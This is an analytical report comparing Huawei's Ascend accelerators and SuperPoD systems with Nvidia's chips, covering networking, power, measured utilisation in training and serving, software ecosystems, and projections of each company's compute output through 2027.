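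The CloudMatrix 384 has 6,912 of these modules, or 18 per chip. Patel and colleagues list them as 400-gigabit modules, while Tom's Hardware lists them as 800-gigabit. The 400-gigabit figure fits the rest of Patel and colleagues' study. A 910C has 2,800 gigabits per second of scale-up bandwidth, which requires seven 400-gigabit modules at the chip's end and seven at the switch's end. These add up to the 14 per chip in the study's subtitle, and the other four would serve the scale-out network.

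In 2022 Nvidia announced a system that used the same approach, the DGX H100 NVL256, which linked 256 chips through two tiers of optical network, but it never put the system into production. Patel and colleagues say it was too expensive, too unreliable and too power-hungry. Huawei went ahead with a larger version three years later. It had fewer alternatives, and its long experience in telecoms gave it a better chance of making the optics work.

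Systems with more parts fail more often. 陶 cites Meta's Llama 3.1 training run on 16,000 Nvidia chips, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. At the same rate per chip, a system with 1,024 chips would be interrupted every two days and one with 8,192 every six hours. These estimates don't count the additional optical modules, which can also fail. A fault in a tightly linked system can also stall more chips than a fault in one small server.

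Xu said Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, partly by detecting faults within about 100 nanoseconds and switching to another path. The Atlas 960E, which Huawei announced in September 2026, uses fewer parts instead. Its Hi-ONE modules sit right beside the processors and carry 7.2 terabits per second each. According to Huawei (2026), 5,500 of them replace 48,000 conventional 800-gigabit modules. TechNode reports 40,000 conventional modules, but 48,000 is almost certainly correct because it gives both sets nearly the same total capacity, between 38 and 40 petabits per second.

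Huawei says the change saves more than 550 kW, about as much as a CloudMatrix 384 uses. It also says the new system runs twice as long between faults and is available 99.8% of the time, which leaves about 17 hours of downtime a year. Epoch AI thinks people underrate how hard it is to build systems of this size, and notes that Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with its 72-chip Blackwell rack.

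### Cheap electricity

Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei's high power use is a drawback but not a limiting one, because China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity. Since 2011, China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity in mainland China cost an average of $90.70 per megawatt-hour in 2022 and that the price had fallen to $56 in some regions by 2025.

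The argument holds up well on cost. A CloudMatrix 384 running all year uses about 4,900 megawatt-hours, which costs $274,000 at $56. Nvidia racks with the same 16-bit performance would use 2,800 megawatt-hours less, so the inefficiency costs roughly $156,000 a year. Over five years that is $780,000, or 15% of the price of the accelerators. Even at the 2022 price it would be only about a quarter. (Cooling would add something to all of these figures.)

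The claim that power isn't a constraint also holds up on capacity, partly because there are so few chips to power. If all 1.5 million of Huawei's estimated chips for 2026 used as much power as those in a CloudMatrix 384, they would need about 2.2 gigawatts, which is tiny compared with an expansion the size of the US grid.

The power penalty grows with newer chips and lower precision. 智东西 reports that each processor module in the Atlas 950 draws 950 watts, so 8,192 of them would draw 7.8 MW before networking and cooling. Nvidia's B300 servers would need about 2.1 MW for the same 16 EFLOPS of FP4, including everything in the server. An operator with a fixed power supply, as in much of the United States, would find that difference hard to accept.

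### Systems planned and systems delivered

In 2025, Huawei planned to put 8,192 chips in the Atlas 950 by the end of 2026 and 15,488 in the Atlas 960 a year later. The systems it has shown since then are much smaller.

| System | Chips | FP4, EFLOPS | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 (2025 plan) | 8,192 | 16 | due Q4 2026 |
| Atlas 950 (as launched) | 1,024 | 2 | on sale since September 2026 |
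| Atlas 960 (2025 plan) | 15,488 | 60 | due Q4 2027 |
| Atlas 960E | up to 4,096 | 16 | announced September 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 2.5 | in use since July 2026 |

Several reports put the Atlas 950 at 1,024 chips. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) reports that the machine had 16 compute cabinets and 1,024 chips when Huawei first exhibited it in Shanghai in July 2026, though the article still gives 8,192 chips as the maximum. 智东西 describes the product that went on sale in September as a 1,024-chip system. 陈 writes that the 960E's 4,096 chips are four times as many as in the previous generation, which implies 1,024 for the Atlas 950. None of these reports mentions a customer with 8,192 chips in one domain, although Huawei has until the end of December to meet its target date.

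A full Atlas 950 would have 6.3 times the FP4 performance of a Rubin rack at Rubin's current rating, but the 1,024-chip version has about 80% of the rack's performance and fills 16 compute cabinets instead of one rack. If all its chips are 950DTs, the smaller version would have 2.6 times the rack's memory bandwidth, so it could do well at decode.

A system of 1,024 chips is also exactly one group in Huawei's hierarchy, so it doesn't need the top layer of switches, which is the part most likely to become congested. Huawei may be waiting for enough 950DTs, or customers may not want to commit 8,192 scarce chips to a single machine. Either way, nobody outside Huawei has yet been able to see how well the top layer works.

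The Atlas 960E will have about a quarter of the chips and FP4 performance of the original Atlas 960 plan, but it will match the FP4 performance of the full Atlas 950 with half as many chips. Huawei may not have dropped the larger design, since Shilov was still describing clusters of 15,488 chips a few days after the launch. Huawei also says it can connect 960Es into clusters of up to a million chips, but those connections lie outside the scale-up domain.

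It is unclear how many 950 systems are in use. Huawei's David Wang said in September that they had entered commercial use at scale, according to 钛媒体's *华为汪涛：昇腾超节点部署超过1000套，昇腾950超节点已规模商用* (2026). Xu said a few weeks later that 950DT systems were still in testing. Both statements could be true if most of the systems in use are a different product. 智东西 also counts the Atlas 850E as a 950 system. It is air-cooled, fits in ordinary data centres and can have as few as 32 chips.

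Deployment of the older CloudMatrix 384 seems to have sped up over the summer. Huawei's count was more than 750 in mid-July 2026, according to *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒* (李, 2026), and passed 1,000 two months later. Taken at face value, these counts imply that the rate rose from about 45 a month to 125. Part of the increase may come from a change in what Huawei counts, because 钛媒体 quotes Wang as giving the 1,000 figure for Ascend SuperPoDs in general, while TechNode applies it to the 910C version alone.

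Nvidia's record is also mixed. Rubin Ultra is running late, but the 2026 system arrived on time. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Rubin racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle in July.

### How many pods the chip supply allows

Linking more chips into each SuperPoD doesn't increase Huawei's total compute, because all the chips come from the same annual supply. Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 950DT chips for 2026 is enough for 39 full Atlas 950s of 8,192 chips each, with almost none left over, or 312 smaller systems of 1,024 chips each. Either way, the total is 640 EFLOPS of FP4, the same as about 250 of Nvidia's Rubin racks.

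This limit also applies to the Atlas 960E. Chinese-made HBM could support about 270,000 960DTs in 2027, enough to fill about 66 systems of 4,096 chips.

McGuire makes the same point with assumptions much more generous to Huawei. If Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, its 1.8 million 910Cs would be enough for fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix 384s, which use 384 chips each. Its five million 950s would be enough for about 600 full Atlas 950s, which use 8,192 each. Nvidia's 21.4 million chips over the same three years would be enough for almost 300,000 racks of 72. In McGuire's median case, Huawei's numbers are half as large.

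Counting systems exaggerates Nvidia's lead because Huawei links many more chips in each one, though Huawei's chips are weaker, so the number of chips per system overstates its strength. One full Atlas 950 has as much FP4 performance as 16 or 17 racks of B300s. At that ratio, 600 of them would equal about 10,000 racks, which is still only a few percent of what Nvidia could build.

In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire said that US government analysts had assumed from the start that China could link its chips without losing performance. A success like the CloudMatrix 384 therefore makes that assumption more realistic but gives no reason to raise their estimates. He said that a rack with 15,000 chips isn't much of an advantage if Huawei can make only four such racks.

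That argument assumes no losses for Nvidia's chips either, but they do have some. If Huawei's larger domains spend less time on communication, its customers could get a higher share of rated performance than Nvidia's do, and the real gap would be narrower than the one on paper. But if Nvidia's customers get 30% of the rated performance, even perfect links and software could give Huawei's customers at most 3.3 times as much from the same rating. That would shrink Epoch AI's 26-fold gap in output for 2026 to about eightfold.

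## What measured workloads show

Utilisation, the share of a chip's rated arithmetic that real workloads obtain, turns a rated gap between two chips into an effective one:

effective gap = rated gap × (Nvidia's utilisation ÷ Huawei's utilisation)

The rated gap is correct if both companies' customers get the same share of their chips' rated performance. In published tests of well-tuned inference, Huawei's engineers got about as large a share from the Ascend 910C as other teams got from the H100. Epoch AI expects the real gap to be wider than the rated one because Nvidia's software is more mature, but these tests don't support that. Training results vary much more, and in one case tuning tripled the performance of a 910C system.

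### How utilisation changes the gap

For training, engineers usually measure model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, plus an attention term that grows with the length of the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that a token uses count. The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass accounts for about four. Inference needs only the forward pass. The guide's rule of thumb is to aim for an MFU above 40% in training and to look for problems below 30%. MFU tends to fall as clusters grow and communication takes up more of the time.

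Two recent training results show how much the correction can matter. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives an MFU of 34.2% for a tuned system of 910Cs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for Nvidia's B300, using a 16-bit rating of 2,250 TFLOPS. That is 3.0 times the 910C's 752, so the effective gap would be:

3.0 × (21 ÷ 34.2) = 1.8

But the same Ascend system managed only 11.7% before tuning, and a well-run Nvidia cluster might reach 40%:

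3.0 × (40 ÷ 11.7) = 10.3

Neither answer is a good estimate of the true gap, because the models were different and the Nvidia run was pretraining, while the Ascend run was the shorter post-training stage. But someone using one utilisation figure from each side can get almost any answer between these two.

### DeepSeek's 60% figure

In early February 2025, social media posts and then the trade press reported that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found that the Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of the H100's inference performance. This is the best-known measurement of an Ascend chip, but it is also one of the least documented. DeepSeek published no technical paper on the test, and the reports left out the model, number format, batch size and latency.

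Without those details, 60% could be a good result or a poor one. The 910C's 16-bit rating is 76% of the H100's, so if both chips ran at 16 bits, the 910C's utilisation would have been about a fifth lower. If the H100 ran the model in FP8 while the 910C had to use 16 bits, the 910C's rating was only 38% of the H100's, and 60% would be impressive. If memory bandwidth limited both chips, their speeds should have been almost equal, and 60% would be disappointing.

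### Huawei's own serving test

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported a much fuller test a few months later. The team came from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models. They served DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix 384. Prefill ran on 96 chips, in six groups of 16. Decode ran on the other 160 chips, which have 320 dies in total, with one expert on each die.

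The prompts were 4,096 tokens long. In prefill, each chip processed 16,384 tokens per batch. In decode, each chip served 96 requests at once and took 49.4 milliseconds per token for each user. The team compared its results with published figures for Nvidia's H100, running the open-source SGLang software, and H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links.

| System | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Prefill per rated TFLOPS | Decode, tokens/s per chip | Decode per rated TFLOPS |
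|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, Huawei's software | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |

The 910C was about 90% as fast as the H100 in both stages. In 8-bit arithmetic, which all these systems used for most of the work, the H100's rating is 1.32 times the 910C's. Prefill throughput per rated TFLOPS can stand in for utilisation here, because the model is the same:

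1.32 × (3.18 ÷ 3.76) = 1.11

Utilisation therefore narrowed the gap slightly. The comparison is less favourable against DeepSeek's test profile, where the 910C reached 72% of the H800's throughput. That H800 figure may reflect an almost perfect balance of work between experts. Assuming perfect balance on the 910C too, Zuo and colleagues project 6,688 tokens per second, or 85% of the H800 figure.

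DeepSeek released R1 in FP8, which the 910C doesn't support, so the team converted the model to 8-bit integers for the test. The 910C can do about 1,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. The converted model scored close to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 90.8 against 91.1. Converting an FP8 model this way therefore raises the 910C's rating from 0.38 of an H100 back to 0.76, at least for serving.

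Huawei's claim to lead in efficiency is much weaker for decode. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so the 910C's 1,943 tokens a second take about 144 trillion operations a second, less than a tenth of the chip's 8-bit rating. Dividing throughput by arithmetic capacity makes little sense when most of that capacity is idle. The 910C produced about 610 tokens a second per TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with about 660 for the H100 and about 700 for the H800 in DeepSeek's test. By that measure the 910C was 8% to 14% behind, although the Nvidia systems had the advantage of larger batches, at 128 requests per chip.

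Other choices in the set-up change the results more than these differences between vendors do. When Zuo and colleagues tightened the limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token, they had to cut the batch from 96 requests to eight, and throughput fell from 1,943 to 538. One of DeepSeek's two prefill figures for the H800 is almost twice the other. The decode results for both the 910C and the H100 assume that the software guesses one extra token correctly 70% of the time, and a real service might do better or worse.

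Nvidia's software has also improved. *ZeRO-Prefill* (2026) describes a method that beat the strongest existing software by 18% to 57% in prefill on eight H200s, depending on prompt length. That gain is at least as large as Huawei's lead over the H100 in prefill per TFLOPS. The test used a different model, but a comparison from mid-2025 is already out of date for Nvidia, and probably for Huawei too.

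### Serving without Huawei's engineers

Ordinary users can have a much harder time. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes using one machine with 16 Ascend 910s to serve DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a version that also handles images. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had to write twelve patches for the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used serving program. Yu also had to leave off several features that should have made the models faster because they caused crashes or wrong answers.

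The chips also faulted under sustained load, so Yu set up a separate program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it after a failure. Total throughput peaked at about four parallel streams of requests and was lower with six. Both models eventually gave correct results.

Yu didn't run the same work on Nvidia chips, so the study can't show how much slower Ascend was. The models were also new and unusual, and Yu expects later software to fix several of the faults. The study is still a useful check on Huawei's test, because most customers' experience will be closer to Yu's than to that of a team with dozens of Huawei engineers.

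### Training: Pangu and R2

The best early evidence on training also comes from Huawei. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how the company's Pangu team trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team reached an MFU of 30.0% and 1.46 million tokens per second, up from 18.9% and 0.61 million on about 4,000 chips. One improvement, a better schedule for passing work between groups of chips, cut idle time from 19% to 10.5%.

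The team also fitted the model to the hardware, simulating about 10,000 designs before choosing one. Among the best eight, a design with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. The team chose matrix sizes that divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that an Ascend chip multiplies.

DeepSeek, by contrast, could not complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Ascend, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to August 2025 press reports cited by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia.

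Both accounts can be true. Huawei designed Pangu around Ascend, while DeepSeek presumably started with a model and code developed on Nvidia chips. MFU also measures how fast a run goes while it is working, whereas DeepSeek's reported problem was finishing one. The R2 story comes from the press rather than from DeepSeek, so it is hard to say whether the chips, the network or the software contributed most to the problem.

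### Training in 2026

Companies have since reported much larger runs. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that a growing number of Chinese laboratories were trying domestic chips for earlier phases of training. But that same month, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chips had succeeded at inference but still struggled with training.

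*SLAI T-Rex* is the best documented of the 2026 results. The researchers post-trained all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on 910Cs in a CloudMatrix 384 system. They raised MFU from the open-source recipe's 11.7% to 34.2%, which made training 2.9 times as fast on the same hardware.

In the team's measurements, communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent running code. The fast network kept traffic between experts, which suits Huawei's large scale-up domains, to only about 8% of the total. Most of the rest came from splitting the model into pieces, which was necessary partly because each 910C die has only 64 GB of memory. The team reduced this communication by splitting some layers less finely and keeping part of the training data structures in the host computers' memory.

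That result is for post-training, which is a much smaller job than training a model from scratch. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to Tom's Hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* used 10,000 examples in its final tuning stage, after some further training on specialised text.

The largest reported pretraining run is for LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from Meituan, a food-delivery company. According to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*, Meituan used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators and no Nvidia hardware. Forkast identifies the chips as Huawei Ascends.

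A cluster of that size could train such a model even at low utilisation, provided the company could keep the chips running. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters per token. If Meituan trained it on 32 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, the run would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 50,000 910Cs, that would take about 10 days at 30% utilisation or 24 days at 12%, not counting interruptions. Low utilisation would still make every experiment take more chip time, which matters more when chips are scarce.

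China Telecom has also trained several models on Ascend. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), written with Huawei, covers models of 105 billion to over a trillion parameters. Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model it pretrained on 8,192 910Cs. Faisal calls it the largest open-weight model trained entirely on Chinese hardware and software, but that seems to conflict with Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which is much larger. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) reports that researchers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the 910C, much as Huawei had done with Pangu.

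DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A completed run would be stronger evidence than most of the results so far, because DeepSeek has reportedly tried and failed to train a model on Ascend before, and it knows how its models perform on Nvidia chips.

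Detailed measurements of the Ascend 950 are still hard to find. Nearly all the measurements above come from the older 910 series, and there is little public evidence of how much of the 950's rated FP8 and FP4 performance real workloads can achieve.

### What CUDA and CANN do

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for its chips, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent, which dates from 2018. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a general framework, and rarely deal with either platform directly. When a model needs to multiply two matrices, the platform provides a kernel, a small program written for that type of chip, and runs it. CUDA and CANN also include compilers and libraries for moving data between chips. A developer whose model uses common operations may notice little difference between the platforms, but one who needs a new operation may find that CANN has no fast kernel for it.

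Huawei's tuned kernels use nearly as much of their chips' capacity as kernels tuned for Nvidia's chips. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, the kernel for R1's attention mechanism used 65.4% of the arithmetic capacity of an Ascend die, compared with 66.7% for DeepSeek's kernel on an H800. When memory was the limit, the Ascend kernel used 84% of the available bandwidth and the H800 kernel used 90%.

Less common kernels can be far less efficient. In *SLAI T-Rex*, the chips' matrix units were busy over 90% of the time when multiplying the experts' matrices. But the slowest kernel, part of V4-Pro's new attention mechanism, took 17% of all computing time and used the vector arithmetic units for less than a tenth of that time. A single training step also launched more than 200,000 kernels, many of which mostly copied numbers or converted them between formats. Combining small kernels avoids much of this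 waste. A compiler can do this automatically on Nvidia chips, but Yu found that it wasn't available for serving models on Ascend.

The software that runs on top of CUDA or CANN can affect performance even more. SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one serving framework and 9,228 with another on the same GB300 rack. That almost fivefold difference is larger than the rated FP8 gap between a B300 and an Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI writes that the choice of framework can change performance more than tenfold.

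### Will Chinese laboratories improve CANN?

CUDA is good partly because leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits, find the bottlenecks and report them. Epoch AI argues that Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei. These laboratories have a strong reason to tune their code because they are short of computing power, and export controls push more of their work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. They also publish more of their methods than American companies do. Better software would attract more users, who would find more problems for Huawei to fix.

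There are signs of this happening. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to overlap computation with communication between experts, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing methods. DeepSeek released only the CUDA version of the code at that point. On 1 December 2026 it also released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Huawei has also contributed a plug-in system to vLLM, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) in the same newspaper.

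AI may also help Huawei catch up. Relatively few programmers know how to write Ascend kernels, but *SLAI T-Rex* presents an AI agent that rewrites slow ones and tests each version on the chip. The same institute then published *AscendGYM* (2026), a set of 48 kernels from real workloads for measuring how well AI systems do this. If agents become good at it, the shortage of experienced Ascend programmers will matter much less. But there is far more CUDA code to train on, so agents will probably remain better at writing code for Nvidia chips for some time.

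Huawei may not catch up quickly, because CUDA is improving too. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Yu found that many Ascend fixes work only for one model and one version of the software. Software gains are also limited, since a system that has gone from 12% to 34% utilisation can't triple its speed again by raising utilisation.

### What a fair test would need

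Most of the favourable Ascend results come from Huawei or its partners, who put a lot of effort into one model at a time. Teams are also more likely to publish a successful run than a failed one, so the R2 episode may not be unusual. Yu's study is more independent, but it covers only one machine. None of this evidence comes from running the same workload on both companies' chips with equal effort.

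Even a simple MFU figure can mislead because teams count operations differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out the core attention calculation and counts six operations per active parameter per token. Counted that way, Pangu Ultra MoE, with 39 billion active parameters and 1.46 million tokens per second, reaches about 57 TFLOPS per chip. If the chips were 910Bs, as in the team's simulations, that is about 16% of their rating instead of the published 30%. Attention would account for some of the difference. The published figures put Pangu well above Nvidia's B300, which is at 21%, but this count puts it below.

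*ForgeTrain* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it uses the same detailed counting method for Ascend chips and H100s. However, the models differ between the two chips and are very small, with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on Ascend and 500 million on the H100.

A good inference test would run the same model on Nvidia and Huawei chips, with the same prompts, answer lengths and latency limit. Each side could use its best number format, as long as the answers stayed equally accurate. The testers would measure how often the extra tokens predicted by speculative decoding are correct, rather than assume a rate. They would also need to say whether they count dies or packages, since some Ascend reports count each 910C as two devices. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) offers a starting point because it records the hardware, number of chips, model, sequence length and batch size for each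 result.

For training, testers should also count the time lost to failures. In the Beam run, restarts alone cut the average MFU from 21% to 18%. An outside group should run the tests twice, once with the standard software and once after giving both companies the same time to tune it. The difference between the two results would show how much performance depends on help from Huawei's engineers.

Until someone does this, there is no strong reason to adjust the rated gap by a large factor in either direction. Applying the prefill result for the 910C and the H100 would reduce Epoch AI's 26-fold gap in 2026 output to about 22-fold. If Nvidia's customers instead got 40% of rated performance in training and Huawei's got 30%, the gap would grow to about 35-fold.

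## The projections of total output to 2027

Two detailed projections turn the ratings and chip counts into yearly totals. McGuire published one in December 2025, and Epoch AI the other in September 2026. Both give a figure of about 4% for Huawei's 2026 output as a share of Nvidia's, though this is McGuire's high case. McGuire expects the share to fall to 1% or 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's inputs imply about the same range if Huawei's prefill chips are counted.

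### McGuire's projection

McGuire assumes a number of chips for each company and year, then multiplies it by each chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the US export rules.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 910Cs | 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 950s | 2 million 950s |
| Huawei, high case | 800,000 910Cs | 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s | 4 million 950s |
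| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |

The median case starts from the highest public estimate for 2025. The high case doubles that estimate, to four times the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips. Nvidia's 4.5 million comes from Jensen Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million chips in 2025, about double its 2024 total. McGuire then increases that figure by 50% a year and assumes that each new Nvidia chip makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second.

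The 2026 result is easy to check. The B300 in Nvidia's racks has a TPP of 60,000, and Nvidia's 2025 plans put Rubin at about 133,000:

Huawei, high case: 1 million × 12,000 + 1 million × 8,000 = 20 billion

Nvidia: 5.4 million × 60,000 + 1.35 million × 133,000 = 504 billion

Huawei's share: 20 ÷ 504 = 4.0%

For 2025, the table below also assumes that Nvidia's Blackwell output is split evenly between the B200 and the B300. For 2027, it also assumes that Rubin Ultra has twice Rubin's performance.

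| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, high case, billion TPP | 9.6 | 20 | 32 |
| Nvidia, billion TPP | 187 | 504 | 1,616 |
| Huawei's share, high case | 5.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Huawei's share, median case | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

These figures match the article's headline results of 5%, 4% and 2% in the high case and 1% by 2027 in the median case. Huawei's share falls because Nvidia's average chip becomes 3.8 times as powerful over the two years, while Huawei's performance per chip falls by a third as it replaces the 910C with the 950. This outweighs Huawei's faster growth in chip count, which is fivefold compared with 2.25-fold for Nvidia.

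For the high case in 2026, the article gives 4% in its summary and conclusion but "about 5 percent" in its discussion of the results, where the median case is under 3%. The figures in the discussion may come from a version of the model without Rubin, since you get 4.9% and 2.5% if Nvidia makes only B300s that year. McGuire also says that three million H200s would be about 9% of Nvidia's 2026 computing power, which implies a total of roughly 530 billion TPP and supports the 4% figure.

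The same check shows a larger discrepancy for 2027. McGuire equates 4.5 million H200s with about 3% of Nvidia's output. Even if that 3% was rounded down from almost 3.5%, Nvidia's total would have to be at least 2 trillion TPP, a quarter more than in the table. McGuire presumably gave Rubin Ultra a much higher rating. If so, Huawei's 2% is probably closer to 1.5% before rounding.

McGuire also writes that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production would still leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output in 2027. This holds even from the high starting point, where a hundredfold increase would yield 80 million 950s with a combined TPP of 640 billion, about 40% of Nvidia's total.

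About two months earlier, in the interview with ChinaTalk, McGuire had estimated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to equal Nvidia. He based that estimate on seven to eight million Nvidia chips, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. The December article also arrives at about 200 million because its count is higher but its ratio is lower, with 10.1 million Nvidia chips that average about 20 times the power of a 950.

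McGuire then calculated that 200 million chips would require 11 million wafers a year, assuming that 30% of dies and 75% of packages work and that half of the factories' capacity goes to Ascend. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have capacity for fewer than one million wafers at 7 nm and below in 2027. McGuire's figure seems to assume one die per chip. The 950 has two, so at the same yields 200 million chips would require about 25 million wafers a year, more than the 17 million that McGuire gives for TSMC's total yearly production.

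### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei can make with its memory supply, then converts the number of each type to H100-equivalents (H100e). The table also gives memory bandwidth in H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100e each | Total H100e | Bandwidth, in H100s | Total, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 | 0.48 | 358,000 |
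| 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 | 0.96 | 411,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 | 1.19 | 382,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 868,000 | | 1,151,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e. The difference of about 1% would disappear if the 910C were rated slightly higher, at 780 TFLOPS, as SemiAnalysis's figures for the CloudMatrix 384 imply.

Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 total at 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100e, or an average of 3.9 H100e per chip. A B300 is worth 2.3 H100s at FP8 and a Rubin about 8.4, so this average implies that roughly a quarter of the chips are Rubins. McGuire's rule gives a similar share of 20%. If Rubin production started more slowly and Rubins made up only 10% of the chips, Nvidia's total would be about 17 million H100e, and Huawei's share would rise from 3.8% to about 5%.

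Epoch AI reports that Huawei's share reaches only 6% at the extremes of its confidence intervals, a 17-fold gap. The central figure may slightly overstate Huawei's share because it uses the 950's roadmap rating of 1,000 FP8 TFLOPS. Huawei sells the 950PR in two versions, rated at 919 and 804 TFLOPS. Huawei's share would be between 3.3% and 3.7%, depending on which versions of the 950 it makes.

Somala and Bye put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia in both total production and performance per chip. A 26-fold gap equals four years of growth if Nvidia's output grows about 2.3-fold a year. That is in line with Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's output will roughly double each year.

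### Chinese-made HBM alone

Epoch AI's most pessimistic projection for Huawei counts only chips with high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. On this basis, Huawei would make 240,000 950DTs in 2026, or about 121,000 H100e, and Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 Huawei could make just under a million H100e, while Nvidia makes nearly a hundred million. Epoch AI summarises Huawei's output as around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, although the 2026 figure is about 0.5%.

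This case leaves out the 750,000 950PRs, whose slower memory could also come from Chinese factories, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so it doesn't cover everything China could make without foreign memory. With those chips included, Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese memory is about 500,000 H100e, or 2.2% of Nvidia's. The narrower case is a good guide to Huawei's capacity for decode and training, where bandwidth matters a lot, but it undercounts capacity for prefill.

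Epoch AI splits the gap in this case into memory and what each company does with it:

gap = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's) × (Nvidia's H100e per GB ÷ Huawei's)

In 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

In 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The supply of usable HBM depends on how many wafers the memory makers start and on yield, the share of that silicon that ends up in working chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's domestic supply grows roughly 12-fold, from about 23 million GB in 2026 to 270 million GB in 2028. Wafer starts account for about a factor of six under the ramp that Epoch AI assumes at CXMT, China's main HBM maker, so yields also have to double. Nvidia's memory supply grows about 1.8-fold over the same period, from a far higher base.

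The second factor, computing power per terabyte of memory, falls for Huawei, partly because of its own chip designs. A 950DT with 96 GB provides 5.3 H100e per terabyte. The 960 has twice the computing power but three times the memory, so it provides only 3.5. Nvidia's figure rises from about 8 for the B300 to about 37 for Epoch AI's median version of Rubin Ultra.

Huawei could put less memory beside each unit of logic, as Nvidia may do with Rubin Ultra. But Epoch AI points out that Huawei would then need more logic for the same amount of memory, which could move the shortage from HBM to SMIC's wafers. Huawei could also use slower memory, although its roadmap has high-bandwidth versions in every generation, which doesn't suggest a complete switch.

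### What these inputs imply for 2027

If Nvidia's output grows at a steady rate between Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and 2028, it would be about 47 million H100e in 2027. An estimate based on chip counts is slightly higher, at about 54 million H100e. It assumes that world HBM supply grows by half, so that Nvidia could make about 7.5 million chips, and that four-fifths of them are Rubins. A round figure of 50 million is close to both estimates.

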